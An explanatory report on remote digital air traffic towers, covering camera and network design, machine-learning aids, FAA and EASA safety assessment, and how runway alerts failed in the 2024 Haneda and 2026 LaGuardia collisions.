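# Human-AI teaming and multimodal machine learning in remote digital towers: how safety is assessed

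## What a remote digital tower is and where machine learning enters

A remote digital tower is a facility from which air traffic controllers manage an airport's traffic using camera images and other data instead of a window view. Cameras on a mast film the runways, taxiways and nearby sky, and a network carries the images to a wall of screens in a control room. The controller talks to pilots by radio, as in any other tower. The control room can be hundreds of kilometres away or on the airport itself, so American officials are replacing the name "remote tower" with "digital tower", according to *Digital Tower (DT) Systems* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control.

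Remote towers began as a way to save money. A controller at an airfield with a few flights a day spends much of a shift waiting, and the tower building needs upkeep however few aircraft use it. A shared centre lets several airports use the same staff and equipment. The Swedish centres at Sundsvall and Stockholm each serve four airports with some 40 to 50 controllers, according to *Delivering air traffic services remotely* by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research.

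Japan has given pilots flight information from a distance since 1974, at first with only a limited picture of the airfield. Full control came much later. The Swedish state provider LFV and the manufacturer Saab ran their first experiments in 2006 and started a full-scale project in 2010. The SESAR Joint Undertaking dates the opening of the Sundsvall centre to 2014, but the first approved operation was in April 2015 according to *Guidance Material for Remote and Digital Towers* by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers. *Guidance Material on remote aerodrome air traffic services* (2023), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), also gives 2015. London City became the first international airport under full remote control in 2021. The largest centre, in Norway, now handles more than a dozen airfields, according to AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now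 Online, More Approved* (2026).

The United States was late to adopt digital towers. The FAA shelved pilot projects in Virginia and Colorado early in the decade while it worked on standards, and announced its first two working towers, at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska, on 6 November 2026, as Daleo reported in *Nation's First Digital ATC Towers Come Online in Florida, Alaska* (2026). They are the first of seven planned sites, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Activates First Digital Towers In Alaska, Florida*. The working towers all handle live traffic, but most of the machine-learning tools researchers have built for them are still prototypes.

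### One landing and one crossing

An airliner is five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) from the runway, and a maintenance van is waiting to cross once the plane has landed. At 140 knots the aircraft will arrive in a little over two minutes. In that time the controller has to find it in the sky, make sure the runway is empty and clear the pilot to land. The controller then watches the touchdown, the roll along the runway and the turn onto a taxiway. The van may cross only when the aircraft is off the runway and the next arrival is far enough out. The driver repeats the crossing instruction over the radio, and the controller watches the van until it has left the runway on the other side.

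Controllers can do much of this work without a window. In any tower, they receive flight plans, wind readings, radio calls and agreements with neighbouring control units through equipment. Some airports also have radar or receivers that plot aircraft and suitably equipped vehicles on a map. Controllers use the window for the rest, such as checking whether the landing gear is down, whether smoke is coming from an engine, whether the van has stopped at the line, and whether something without a transponder, like a deer or a dropped toolbox, is lying in the way.

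EU rules require continuous control by visual observation, backed by a surveillance system such as radar where one exists, and they allow a camera system to replace the view from the window. Because nobody can look in every direction at once, even from a glass tower, EASA interprets "continuous" as maintaining continuous awareness by scanning. EASA also distinguishes between detecting that something is there, recognising what kind of thing it is, and identifying it as one particular aircraft or vehicle. For example, a controller might detect a speck five miles out, recognise it as a twin-engined jet, and then identify it as the flight they are expecting. In the United States, the FAA held five workshops with its own specialists and the controllers' union between December 2018 and April 2019. The participants linked each visual need to a control rule and a tower service, according to the FAA's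 *Overarching Remote Towers Operational Visual Requirements* (2019).

The main fear in this scene is a runway incursion, the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. EASA reproduces a list of 37 operational hazards from European safety studies, and several apply to the two minutes described above: the controller mishandles the landing aircraft's exit, sends the van across an occupied runway, lets an aircraft land on an occupied runway, or notices an intruder too late. All of these can also happen in an ordinary tower, but a remote tower adds new causes.

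### From the camera to the controller's screen

The common design puts fixed cameras on one mast and joins their pictures into a panorama. Large airports may instead spread cameras around the field, and an extra camera can watch a distant holding point or a blind corner. Ice, insects, bird droppings, low sun or glare at night can each hide part of the runway, so EASA wants the cameras cleaned at short notice where technical protection falls short. Some cameras also show dusk brighter than it is. This lets the controller see things that a person at the airport could not, but the controller may misjudge when it is dark and choose the wrong airfield lighting. A flat screen does not remove the cues people use to judge distance across an airfield. Depth perception from having two eyes works only up to about six metres, and beyond that people rely on size, motion and landmarks, which the screen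 still shows.

The network carries the pictures, the radio, the lines to drivers on the ground, and the commands to runway lights and navigation aids. It also adds delay. EASA cites a recommended maximum of one second between an event and its appearance on the screen, though each tower's own safety assessment sets the final figure. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 70 metres in that second. Limited bandwidth also forces a compromise between sharper images, which help the controller recognise small objects, and more frames per second, which make braking, turns and flashing lights easier to see.

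A cut cable is worse than a slow one because it can take away the picture, radio and lighting controls together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly separate safeguards. A controller in an ordinary tower could use a handheld radio, but a controller in another city is out of range. EASA therefore recommends two physically separate connections and a third, independent one for emergency radio. Saudi Arabia, which has provided a flight information service to Al-Ula airport from Jeddah since May 2025, made agreements with two telecom companies. In *Remote Aerodrome Air Traffic Services in Saudi Arabia* (2025), a paper for the assembly of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, the country ranks the camera system and the data links as the most critical parts of the system.

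According to CANSO, many display walls compress the 360-degree view around the camera mast into 180 to 220 degrees of screen. 90 degrees of the airfield then takes up only 45 to 55 degrees of the wall, and the controller has to learn the new geometry. Information can also be lost where two images meet, so designers try to keep the seams away from holding points and runway entrances. The worst fault is probably a frozen picture, which a conventional tower's windows can't produce. A frozen view of an empty runway looks exactly like a live one. EASA expects the system to let the controller notice frozen, delayed or corrupt images.

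A camera that pans, tilts and zooms replaces the binoculars. The controller uses it to check landing gear or inspect an object on the runway, which can take longer than with binoculars if the camera is awkward to control. The zoom camera can also fill in for a broken fixed camera, according to the Saudi paper to ICAO, but the controller then can't use it in place of binoculars. EASA asks providers to account for both uses when they decide how reliable the zoom camera must be.

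Microphones relay the sound of the airfield, which can alert a controller to an engine starting or to an aircraft outside the cameras' view. Wind on the microphone can drown out these sounds. Many large airports already insulate their towers against noise, and EASA lets the local safety assessment determine whether to relay sound.

Overlays are graphics and text shown over the video, such as runway outlines, wind readings or a flight's callsign beside the aircraft. They can cover something important or disappear. A controller used to finding aircraft by their labels at night will be slower without them, so EASA asks for procedures for when overlays are lost, as well as a switch to turn them off.

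The last component is the recorder, which EASA recommends using to store what the controller saw on the screen, including overlays, as well as the sensor data. From the camera feed alone, an investigator could tell that the camera had captured the van, but not whether the controller's screen had shown it.

### Five degrees of machine help

Once the view is digital, software can process it before the controller sees it. The most limited form of help is an enhanced image, such as a thermal view that shows a warm engine in the dark or a picture filtered to sharpen contrast. The controller still has to find and judge everything in the image. But the enhancement changes the job, because a controller with a clear thermal picture may forget that the pilot is looking into fog.

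The next aid is a label on an object. The trade magazine Airport Improvement (2025) lists boxes around aircraft, projected approach slope lines and thermal cameras among the aids at Bartow. A label may draw on radar or transponder data, or on the video itself. The FAA ruled out radar data for the camera-only towers in its *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) for Non-Federal Applications* (2021).

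An alert goes further, because the software selects what deserves attention. The Flight Safety Foundation, describing European trials of remote towers, mentions alerts for live animals, birds and foreign objects. Advice would add a proposed action, such as holding the van because the next arrival is 90 seconds out. EASA already wants the technical monitoring system in remote towers to give a more modest kind of advice by suggesting repairs when equipment fails.

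At the action level, the machine carries out the step itself. Some zoom cameras lock onto a moving aircraft and follow it unaided. This is harmless because the controller can steer the camera back if it follows the wrong aircraft. A machine that cleared the van to cross would be directing traffic, and the controller might have only seconds to undo a mistake. The risk therefore depends on both what the machine controls and how far up this scale it sits.

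Fixed-rule software and a learned model can both put the same box on the screen. In fixed-rule software, an engineer writes down every condition in advance, for example that an alarm sounds if a transponder reports a position inside the runway outline while an arriving aircraft is less than two miles away. Anyone with the code can read the rule, and mistakes usually come from bad input or a case the engineer did not foresee. To build a learned model, people mark the vehicles and aircraft in thousands of pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the marks. The model can then find a van that has no transponder. But nobody can point to a line of code that made it miss a grey van in drizzle, and good results on sunny pictures are weak evidence that it will work in snow.

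Labels from radar need no machine learning. Labels from video can come from a fixed rule, such as marking whatever has moved between successive frames, or from a learned model, such as a neural network that picks out vehicles. EASA refers only to "image processing techniques", which covers both.

*Trustworthy AI gives remote digital towers a boost*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, seems to overstate the use of artificial intelligence when it says that most of today's remote towers rely on it. EASA counts only the display and the zoom camera as basic features. The features it classes as advanced range from thermal cameras to object tracking. Several of these need no learned model, and none recommends or issues a clearance. CANSO noted in January 2021 that some of the enhanced features were still in early development and that their benefit and feasibility were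 unsettled. The CORDIS article is about TRUSTY, a research prototype that uses learned models to detect objects in video and transcribe pilots' radio calls so that it can raise danger alerts. Professional and student air traffic staff have tried it in simulated scenarios.

### Terms for a shared task

Video and radio are two modalities, or kinds of input data. Multimodal machine learning uses two or more modalities for one task. For example, a multimodal model could combine radio audio of the driver accepting an instruction to hold with video of the van rolling forward, and raise an alert. Running a video detector and a speech transcriber side by side without combining their information is not multimodal learning.

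In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task, and each acts on what the other does. This works only if the person's trust is calibrated, meaning that their reliance matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. For example, a controller might rely on a detector at noon but scan the runway more closely in fog, where the detector performs worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output, or its lack of output, without enough checking. In runway monitoring, a missing alert is harder to catch than a false one because it gives the controller no cue to look again.

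Transparency is the degree to which people can inspect a system's inner workings directly. Explainability is the ability to give a user understandable, relevant and timely reasons for an output. A system can have one without the other. An engineer can inspect forty lines of alarm logic, but a controller with ten seconds to act can't use them. A neural network that nobody can read may still have a display that outlines a van and shows that it has passed the holding line, though the display may not reflect what the network computed. In the CORDIS article, TRUSTY coordinator Mobyen Uddin Ahmed describes turning "black-box" towers into transparent "white-box" ones, but the dashboards and narrated reasons in the same article are means of explanation.

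Two numbers describe how well a detector performs. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it reports. Suppose that 100 vehicles and animals stray onto a runway over some period, and the system makes 120 reports, 90 of them correct. Its precision is 90 out of 120, or 75%, and its recall is 90 out of 100, or 90%. The 30 incorrect reports are false alarms, and the ten strays it failed to report are missed detections. At a quieter airport with only ten strays over the same period, a detector with the same recall would catch nine. If shadows and passing birds set it off as often as before, there would still be 30 false alarms, and precision would drop to 9 out of 39, or 23%. A controller there would soon learn that most alarms are false.

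Safety assurance is the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. A detector's precision and recall can be only part of that evidence. EASA lists the hazard "Remote ATC fails to detect in time runway incursions (aircraft or vehicles)", where "remote ATC" means the whole control service, including people and equipment. A detector with 90% recall misses one incursion in ten, which the controller must then find. Whether the controller finds it depends on the screen, the weather, the workload, and whether they still look for incursions after months of mostly correct alerts.

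## How camera-only towers were approved in the United States and Europe

The FAA's requirements for digital towers do not call for machine learning. Controllers interpret the picture themselves, so the FAA had to decide whether cameras, a network and screens could replace a window. A company that adds a machine-learning tool to an approved tower has to work within the FAA's existing limits on delay, failure and alarms.

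### The 2021 safety assessment

The FAA's 2021 operational safety assessment covers the simple case of one airport with one runway, in weather good enough for pilots to fly by sight. The airport is in Class D airspace, which generally reaches from the ground to 2,500 feet (about 760 metres) above the airport. The controller has the camera view, a radio and the usual tower equipment, but the view includes no radar or transponder data. Controllers offer the same 24 services as in a conventional tower, but they may not use the screens for "tower-applied visual separation", in which a controller keeps two airborne aircraft apart by watching both.

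Nine people voted on the hazards during 2020. Seven came from FAA offices, one from the controllers' union and one from the technicians' union. For each required function, they considered what would happen if it failed completely, failed partly or gave false information, and rated the worst credible outcome on the FAA's five-step scale. They identified 15 hazards.

| Severity | Typical effect | Hazards with this rating |
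|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Slightly more work for the controller, or a runway incursion with no immediate danger (Category D) | Nine: loss of less important parts of the picture, and faults in the signal lamp or airfield sound |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, or an incursion with ample time to avoid a collision (Category C) | None |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, or an incursion with a significant risk of collision (Category B) | Six: a blackout, a delayed, frozen or unsynchronised picture, and two faults involving the maintenance terminal |
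| Hazardous | A narrowly avoided collision (Category A) | None |
| Catastrophic | A collision or a death | None |

The assessment's summary still lists one of the six, a shutdown caused by the maintenance terminal, under its earlier rating of Minor.

A full risk assessment combines severity with likelihood. The panel rated only severity, and the FAA used those ratings to set numerical limits on how often each failure may occur, instead of sorting the hazards into likelihood classes. The panel also assumed that controllers and pilots respond without error to what they see and hear, which largely excludes automation bias.

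The panel argued longest about a blackout of the screens. The controller would notice a blackout immediately and could warn pilots by radio. The panel estimated that shutting down the service completely would take 60 to 120 seconds. Seven members first rated the hazard Minor, because pilots in good weather look out for other aircraft and can abandon a landing. The two union members replied that no conventional tower loses its whole view in an instant, and that nobody had verified the procedures meant to contain the failure. After another meeting in October 2020, the panel voted five to four that the effect on flight crews was Major, which decided the final rating.

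### A frozen picture, from cause to test

The panel traced a frozen picture to equipment failure, design errors in hardware or software, or mistakes during installation. In its scenario, one aircraft is approaching the runway while another, already cleared for take-off, waits at the edge. The screen freezes, so when the second aircraft rolls onto the runway, the screen still shows it waiting. By the time the controller notices and cancels the take-off, the two aircraft may be close enough for a Category B incursion.

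All but one panel member rated this hazard Major. The dissenter, from the office that wrote the FAA's visual requirements, cited trials at Leesburg in Virginia and Fort Collins in Colorado, where controllers could quickly spot a freeze because trees, flags and clouds stopped moving. The dissenter added that known systems show both aircraft on the same screen, that the departing aircraft would soon appear on a neighbouring screen that still worked, and that controllers watch closely after clearing an aircraft for take-off. These arguments are good for a busy airport in windy weather, but other panel members had pointed out that a freeze is harder to notice in low light and when there is little traffic, and remote towers were first built for quiet airfields.

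The Major rating led to three safety objectives: limit picture delay, limit the chance of an undetected malfunction, and alert the controller quickly. The FAA turned each into a recommended requirement in 2021 and later revised two of them. The current figures are in the FAA's *Remote Tower (RT) Systems Minimum Functional and Performance Requirements for Non-federal Applications* (2024), the latest draft on the FAA's programme page.

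The limit on delay is still one second, but the FAA now requires a faster alarm. In 2021 it wanted the system to notify the controller within two seconds of a failure. It now requires a visible and audible alarm within one second of the picture becoming misleading. If a picture counts as misleading once it is more than a second old, as in the 2021 definition, the alarm can still come up to two seconds after the picture freezes. An aircraft at 140 knots covers about 140 metres in that time.

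The FAA has loosened its limit on undetected malfunctions. In 2021 it proposed a probability of at most one in a million per 60 seconds. The 2024 limit is three in 100,000 per 120 seconds, which is 15 times as high over the same period. At a constant failure rate, the 2021 limit allows one such malfunction in about 16,700 hours of operation, and the 2024 limit allows one in about 1,100 hours. A tower open twelve hours a day would reach those totals in almost four years and about three months, respectively. The two limits are not fully comparable, because the FAA now counts any failure that contributes to a Major hazard, whereas in 2021 it counted pictures that exceeded the delay limit. "Undetected" means undetected by the system's own monitors, so a controller or pilot may still notice the fault.

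The change probably reflects how much the FAA relies on people and procedures for protection. In 2021 it left open how much of each hazard the equipment itself had to prevent. The 2024 development standards take "operational barriers and mitigations" into account. Hardware that could mislead the controller has to meet level D on an aviation scale from A (strictest) to E.

The FAA also suggests how to test the alarm. An engineer creates a fault and measures the delay between the picture becoming misleading and the alarm appearing. During the test, the network carries its highest expected load, and optional functions that could slow the system are switched on. The engineer repeats the test for every monitor. This measures how fast each monitor reacts to a fault it was designed to detect. It provides no evidence that the system meets the probability limit, because that depends on the faults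 the monitors fail to detect.

### What the picture has to show

The FAA's *Remote Tower System Pilot Program Operational Visual Requirements* (2023) lists 89 visual tasks a controller must be able to perform, such as recognising an aircraft on the runway or observing which way it is moving. Each entry names the type of display required for the task. The primary display is a fixed 360-degree view. A secondary display shows a fixed part of the airfield, and a tertiary display can be aimed, like a zoom camera. To judge the distance between two aircraft, the controller has to see both in the same view, because two cameras with different angles could make the gap look wrong.

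The FAA expects a system to meet every entry in ideal conditions, but not at all times. It points out that darkness, smoke and workload also limit what controllers see from a conventional tower.

The 2024 technical requirements add numbers:

| Feature | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Main picture | Continuous, fixed 360-degree view from visible-light cameras |
| Frame rate | At least 25 frames per second |
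| Delay from event to screen | At most 1 second |
| Images from several cameras | From the same moment, within one frame |
| Zoom by camera or software | At least sevenfold; turns 60 degrees in 2 seconds and 180 degrees in 4 |
| Loss of the picture | Probability of at most 1.5 in 100,000 per 120 seconds |
| Switch to a backup component | 3 seconds if automatic, 30 if manual |
| Average repair time | At most 2 hours |
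| Recordings | Kept for 45 days |

To measure the video delay, engineers put one clock in front of the airfield camera and a synchronised clock beside the controller's screen. A test camera photographs the second clock together with the on-screen image of the first. The delay is the difference between the two times plus the interval between two frames. The longest delay measured must not exceed one second.

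The visual requirements include some detection distances, but the 2024 technical requirements set no minimum distance of their own for seeing a person, vehicle or small aircraft. Each manufacturer states the distances its system can achieve, and these limit where an airport may install it. In the suggested test, an observer looks for black silhouettes on a white background, in bright daylight with at least ten kilometres of visibility. This makes systems easy to compare, but the results would probably overstate how far away a controller could see a grey aircraft against haze, which is a much harder target.

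The requirements give no direct figure for availability, the share of time the system works, but the FAA derives one from two other limits. If the chance of losing the picture is 1.5 in 100,000 per 120 seconds, the average time between losses is 120 ÷ 0.000015, or 8 million seconds, which is about 2,222 hours. With an average repair time of two hours, availability is 2,222 ÷ (2,222 + 2), or about 99.9%. A tower open around the clock would be without its picture for about eight hours a year. The actual downtime would be longer, because the two-hour repair time excludes the technician's travel and any wait for spare parts.

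An availability of 99.9% puts the system in the FAA's "essential" category, for services whose loss reduces capacity without compromising safety. That category is hard to reconcile with the panel's 2020 vote, in which a narrow majority found that a sudden blackout could seriously reduce the safety margin. The FAA requires at least two separate ways of providing any service in its "safety-critical" category.

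### Tracking boxes and automatic alerts

Manufacturers may add a box that follows an aircraft, which the FAA calls "box-and-track." The FAA treats this feature as an optional supplement, along with text overlays and infrared images. Manufacturers can't use box-and-track to compensate for a weak main picture, and virtual overlays may not replace physical landmarks. Supplementary video must run at 25 frames per second or more and meet the same one-second limit on delay. Overlays must not interfere with the controller's work, and the recorder must store them. The FAA also recommends a single control that removes all overlays at once.

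No requirement specifies how many aircraft a tracker must find or how often it may mark the wrong object. The manufacturer assesses optional functions through its own safety process, and in 2021 the FAA planned to examine their hazards when it reviewed each company's design. If a tracker shares equipment with the main picture, it may have to meet a higher development standard, because a fault in the tracker could also damage the picture. The 2024 requirements don't cover integration with radar or transponder data, so a tracker within their scope has to work from video. They also don't distinguish fixed-rule software from learned models. The FAA refers manufacturers to ED-240 for design advice. ED-240 is a European standard for remote tower cameras, and its revised version also covers visual tracking.

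The alarms and alerts in the 2024 requirements concern the tower's own equipment, not traffic. They cover a lost or misleading picture, a part that needs repair, and a security threat. An alert that a van has entered the runway is neither required nor forbidden, and would presumably count as another optional function for the manufacturer to justify.

The panel's 2021 papers include a general table for rating failures of surveillance equipment, though panel members disagreed about whether it suited cameras. The table rates the loss of an alert function as Major and false alarms as Minimal, because false alarms add only slightly to the controller's work. This ranking is reasonable for a single event, but it leaves out how months of false alarms affect whether the controller still reacts to a real alarm.

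### From Leesburg to Bartow

The FAA wrote many of these rules while it was still running its trials. At Leesburg, controllers could keep working for up to four hours after losing less important parts of the picture, and indefinitely without airfield sound. The panel therefore rated both failures Minimal. In 2022, after evaluations at two trial sites, FAA specialists and the controllers' union revised the visual requirements, adding the third type of display and measuring detection distances from a single reference point.

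The FAA shelved both the Leesburg project and the Colorado project, at the airport shared by Fort Collins and Loveland, to concentrate on standards, so neither led directly to an approved tower. This was hard on the companies involved, which had built their systems before the FAA decided what a system had to do. The FAA noted in its own 2021 assessment that no approved set of requirements existed yet. According to AIN, the programme then seemed to languish until Congress, in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, directed the agency to set up a formal programme.

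A manufacturer now applies for System Design Approval, which covers the design of a product, not a particular airport. The FAA evaluates the system at its technical centre in Atlantic City, New Jersey. Its air traffic organisation separately assesses the system against the 89 visual requirements to decide whether controllers can provide all tower services with it. A system that passes both reviews goes on a list of qualified products. In November 2026 the Austrian manufacturer Frequentis announced in *FAA Approval for Digital Tower Operations Opens New Era for US Airports* (2026) that it had received the first such approval.

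The towers at Bartow and Kenai began operating the same month, under what *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* (Ryan, 2026) describes as a newly approved FAA programme. Both are too new to have a meaningful safety record.

After a design is approved, there is still work to do at each airport. In 2021 the FAA assumed that every installation would have its own approved safety case. At Montgomery County Airpark in Maryland, one of the next five sites, the owner and the county still have to agree to the tower. The FAA then has to complete an environmental review, establish the controlled airspace and commission the system. AIN reported that a local aviation society in Venice, Florida, estimates that the tower there may be finished by mid-2028.

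The 2024 American requirements also apply only to centres that serve a single airport, so they don't cover the shared centres that European providers hoped would save money.

### The European route

European providers opened remote towers years before the FAA approved one, and they did so through a different process. EASA's guidance on remote towers is not binding, but Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires an air traffic service provider to assess every planned change to its "functional system". That term covers people, procedures and equipment, all of which change when cameras replace a window.

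The provider first tells its national authority about the change. It then identifies the hazards, analyses the risks and sets safety criteria that it can verify. Meeting these criteria should leave the service at least as safe as before. If safety would drop, the provider has to justify this, for example by showing that a later improvement will offset a temporary reduction. The assessment also has to cover the move into service and how staff will work when part of the system has failed. The provider also specifies what it will monitor afterwards to check that the criteria are still met.

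The authority decides whether to review a change in detail based on how severe the consequences could be and how complex or unfamiliar the provider's safety argument is. If it reviews a change, the provider has to wait for approval before putting the change into service.

The two approaches can lead to different requirements for the same equipment. The FAA requires airfield sound in every digital tower, even though its panel rated the loss of sound as Minimal, while EASA leaves the choice to the local safety assessment. A one-second limit on delay is mandatory in the United States but only recommended in Europe. A European provider can therefore adapt a tower to its traffic and terrain, or serve several airports from one centre, without waiting for a national rule. But its evidence applies only to one service in one place, so another airport can't simply adopt the result.

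In Europe, a provider that adds a machine-learning video detector to an existing remote tower changes its functional system and has to assess the change, even if the cameras and screens stay the same. It also has to assess the change when the supplier retrains the detector on new images and delivers it as a software update.

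## Two runway collisions and the alerts meant to prevent them

Two recent collisions, at Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024 and New York's LaGuardia in March 2026, provide detailed evidence about runway alerts. Controllers at both airports worked in conventional towers, with windows, and the investigators describe no machine-learning model in either tower. The alerting software calculated positions from radar and radio signals and compared the tracks of aircraft and vehicles. The Japanese investigation was still open in September 2026 and the American findings are preliminary, so the accounts of the causes may change.

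### Haneda, 2 January 2024

A Japan Coast Guard turboprop carrying supplies for earthquake victims was taxiing out that evening while a Japan Airlines Airbus A350 with 379 people on board approached the same runway. For its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024), the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) reconstructed what happened from radio recordings, flight recorders and interviews.

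| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:44:56 | The controller clears the airliner to land. It is about five nautical miles out. |
| 17:45:14 | The controller tells the Coast Guard crew: "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." The first officer reads this back correctly. |
| 17:46:13 | The Coast Guard aircraft crosses the holding line. |
| 17:46:20 | A warning appears on the tower's displays. |
| 17:46:46 | The Coast Guard aircraft lines up on the runway and waits. |
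| 17:47:12 | A colleague in the radar room asks the controller what the airliner is doing. |
| 17:47:27 | The airliner, which has just touched down, hits the Coast Guard aircraft from behind. |
| 17:47:28 | The warning ends. |

Five of the six people on the Coast Guard aircraft died. Everyone on the airliner escaped before fire destroyed it.

The controller used "number one" to mean first in line for take-off. The captain remembered an instruction to line up on the runway and wait, and assumed the controllers were giving the relief flight priority. The crew ran the checklist that follows a clearance to enter the runway, then taxied onto it. Haneda has red stop lights at its holding lines, but they were out of service during construction work, and controllers normally use them only when visibility drops to about 600 metres.

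The controller had watched the Coast Guard aircraft head for the holding point and then turned to other tasks. Two seconds before the aircraft crossed the holding line, the radar room asked for shorter gaps between arrivals. The controller looked at the airport surface display, saw a queue of departures and refused. Meanwhile, an airliner had stopped behind another on the taxiway, which reminded the controller of a collision between two taxiing aircraft six months earlier. The controller watched how the ground controller handled this, then watched the A350 come down to the runway, waiting for it to pass so that the Coast Guard aircraft could enter.

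### Why nobody acted on the warning

The warning lasted 68 seconds. FlightGlobal pointed out that it began seven seconds after the aircraft crossed the holding line, when the airliner was still more than a minute away. That left plenty of time to order a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing and climb away.

The runway turned yellow on the surface display, and the labels of the two aircraft changed colour. The tower had 14 screens that could show such warnings, but none made a sound. The military-run tower at New Chitose airport had used a similar system with three levels of alarm sound since 2013.

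The software used a fixed rule to look for anything on the runway side of the holding line, with a time setting of 48 seconds before the arriving aircraft was due to cross the start of the runway. The designers added a safety margin because position measurements contain errors and a transponder's antenna is some way behind the aircraft's nose. As a result, the system sometimes warned of a conflict when the runway was clear. It could also go off during normal, safe operations.

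The runway controller told the JTSB that these warnings and the lack of sound made the system hard to rely on, and did not know whether a warning had appeared that evening. The ground controller and the tower coordinator had similar opinions of the system and did not recall a warning either. The coordinator would not normally have expected to act on one. The tower had no written procedure for responding to a warning, no formal training on it, and no material explaining what triggered one.

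The JTSB's second progress report, *海上保安庁所属ボンバルディア式ＤＨＣ－８－３１５型ＪＡ７２２Ａ及び日本航空株式会社所属エアバス式Ａ３５０－９４１型ＪＡ１３ＸＪの航空事故調査について* (2025), cites an earlier case in Japan, a near-collision off the coast in January 2001 in which violent evasive action injured people on board an airliner. Controllers then had a conflict alert for aircraft in flight, but they had no rules for responding to it, and nobody had taught them that it might not work as designed. The JTSB is now examining whether the aviation authority had any effective way to collect controllers' complaints about the runway warning and improve it. The tower had a position for a second person to monitor traffic, but that person normally watched a different runway.

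In June 2024, a government panel proposed adding an alarm sound in case a controller overlooked the display, according to ABC News' *Japanese government panel proposes air traffic control measures to boost safety*. The transport ministry added the sound that October and stopped assigning someone to watch the display constantly, according to its progress list, *羽田空港航空機衝突事故対策検討委員会 中間取りまとめで提言された対策の進捗状況一覧*. It also planned a separate, more urgent alarm for imminent danger. Other measures were meant to reduce the need for warnings or have more people watching, including crew communication training for pilots and 56 controllers in a new coordinating role at seven airports, according to Japan's *Updates of Measures to Prevent Runway Incursions in Response to the Accident* (2026).

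The sound makes a warning harder to miss but doesn't reduce false warnings, and a false warning that beeps is more annoying than one that only changes a colour. Two levels of alarm could help if the urgent one is rare enough for controllers to take it seriously.

### LaGuardia, 22 March 2026

Shortly before midnight, a regional jet operated by Jazz Aviation for Air Canada landed at LaGuardia and hit a fire truck crossing the runway. Both pilots died, and 39 people went to hospital, six with serious injuries. A month later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published a second-by-second account in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026).

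Two controllers were on duty, the usual number for that shift. One was coordinating the response to an emergency on another aircraft, so the other was giving instructions on both the tower and ground frequencies. Seven emergency vehicles needed to cross the runway, but another transmission drowned out their first call to the tower.

At 23:37:04 the controller cleared the lead truck and the vehicles behind it to cross. The airliner was then 130 feet (40 metres) above the ground and about 1.3 kilometres from the crossing. The truck's crew read back the clearance at 23:37:07, and the truck began to move. Five seconds later the controller gave another aircraft a taxi instruction, then immediately told the truck to stop. The truck kept accelerating, and by 23:37:17 it had passed the holding line. The controller called again at 23:37:20. The collision came about four seconds later, some 20 seconds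 after the clearance.

LaGuardia's surface surveillance system, ASDE-X, combines radar with signals from transponders, the radio units that transmit an aircraft's or vehicle's identity. It can warn controllers of a conflict by sight and sound, but it gave no alert that night. None of the seven vehicles had a transponder, and they were standing so close together that their radar echoes kept merging and separating. At the time of the accident, the display showed only two targets for the seven vehicles. The system could not establish a reliable track for the truck, so it could not compare the truck's path with the airliner's.

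A second warning system did work. ASDE-X switches on red lights in the pavement when an aircraft approaches, and those at the crossing lit up 13 seconds before the controller gave the clearance. The lights depend only on the aircraft's track, so the missing truck track did not affect them. They went out about three seconds before the collision, as designed, because the aircraft had almost reached the crossing. By then the truck was at the runway's edge. The truck also had a tablet that could alert its crew when they approached a runway, but it could not predict a collision.

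It is still unclear why the crew drove past the red lights. 福原 (2026) notes in a Japanese analysis of the accident, *2026年3月22発生 ラガーディア空港における航空機と航空機救難消防車両の衝突事故の概要・調査状況について*, that under FAA guidance, drivers should stop at red lights and contact the tower if they have a conflicting clearance. The crew may have misunderstood the lights, given more weight to the controller's permission, or made a mistake.

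Public discussion quickly centered on the missing transponders. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said they should be standard equipment, but that investigators needed to do more work to determine whether an alert could have prevented the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May 2025, the FAA had urged but not required airports with systems like LaGuardia's to fit them. After the accident, the FAA sped up a plan to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles. That plan would not have covered the truck at LaGuardia, which belonged to the Port Authority. On 31 March 2026, nine days after the LaGuardia collision, Japan made transmitters mandatory for vehicles entering runways at its major airports.

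### Five ways an alert can fail

The sensors may miss an aircraft or vehicle, or lose track of it. The software may have good position data and still raise no alert. A person may not notice the alert, or may notice it and not believe it. Even an alert that everyone believes can come too late. LaGuardia has two columns because the controllers and the truck's crew relied on different warnings.

| Failure | Haneda, warning to controllers | LaGuardia, alert to controllers | LaGuardia, red lights for the truck |
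|---|---|---|---|
| No detection | No; the system tracked both aircraft | Partly; radar detected the vehicles but could not follow them separately | No; the system tracked the airliner |
| No alert | No; the warning lasted 68 seconds | Yes | No; the lights were on for about 30 seconds |
| Alert not noticed | Yes; no controller recalled seeing it | Does not apply | Unknown |
| Alert not believed | Probably contributed; controllers already distrusted the system | Does not apply | Unknown |
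| Alert too late | No | Possibly, if an alert had come | No; the lights came on before the clearance |

The alert at Haneda was working, but the evidence is that nobody noticed it. Distrust is hard to rule out as a cause, because a controller who expects warnings to be false has little reason to check for them. False alarms, which the FAA panel's table rates as Minimal, had probably led the controllers to look at the display less long before that evening, and so helped make the alert ineffective.

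The LaGuardia alert failed even though the radar had detected something on the taxiway. The radar return could have been one truck or four, which made it of little use for a conflict alert. A simple count of missed detections would not include this case.

Better tracking might not have been enough. Until 23:37:07 the truck was standing where it was allowed to, well back from the runway. An alert triggered when the truck crossed the holding line would have reached the controller about seven seconds before the collision, after the controller had already called for the truck to stop. An alert based on the truck's predicted path could have come sooner. But four seconds after it set off, the truck was doing only 10 knots and was still about 125 metres from the runway's edge. Many vehicles at that speed and distance stop at the line, and a system that warned about all of them would soon have the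 same problem as Haneda's.

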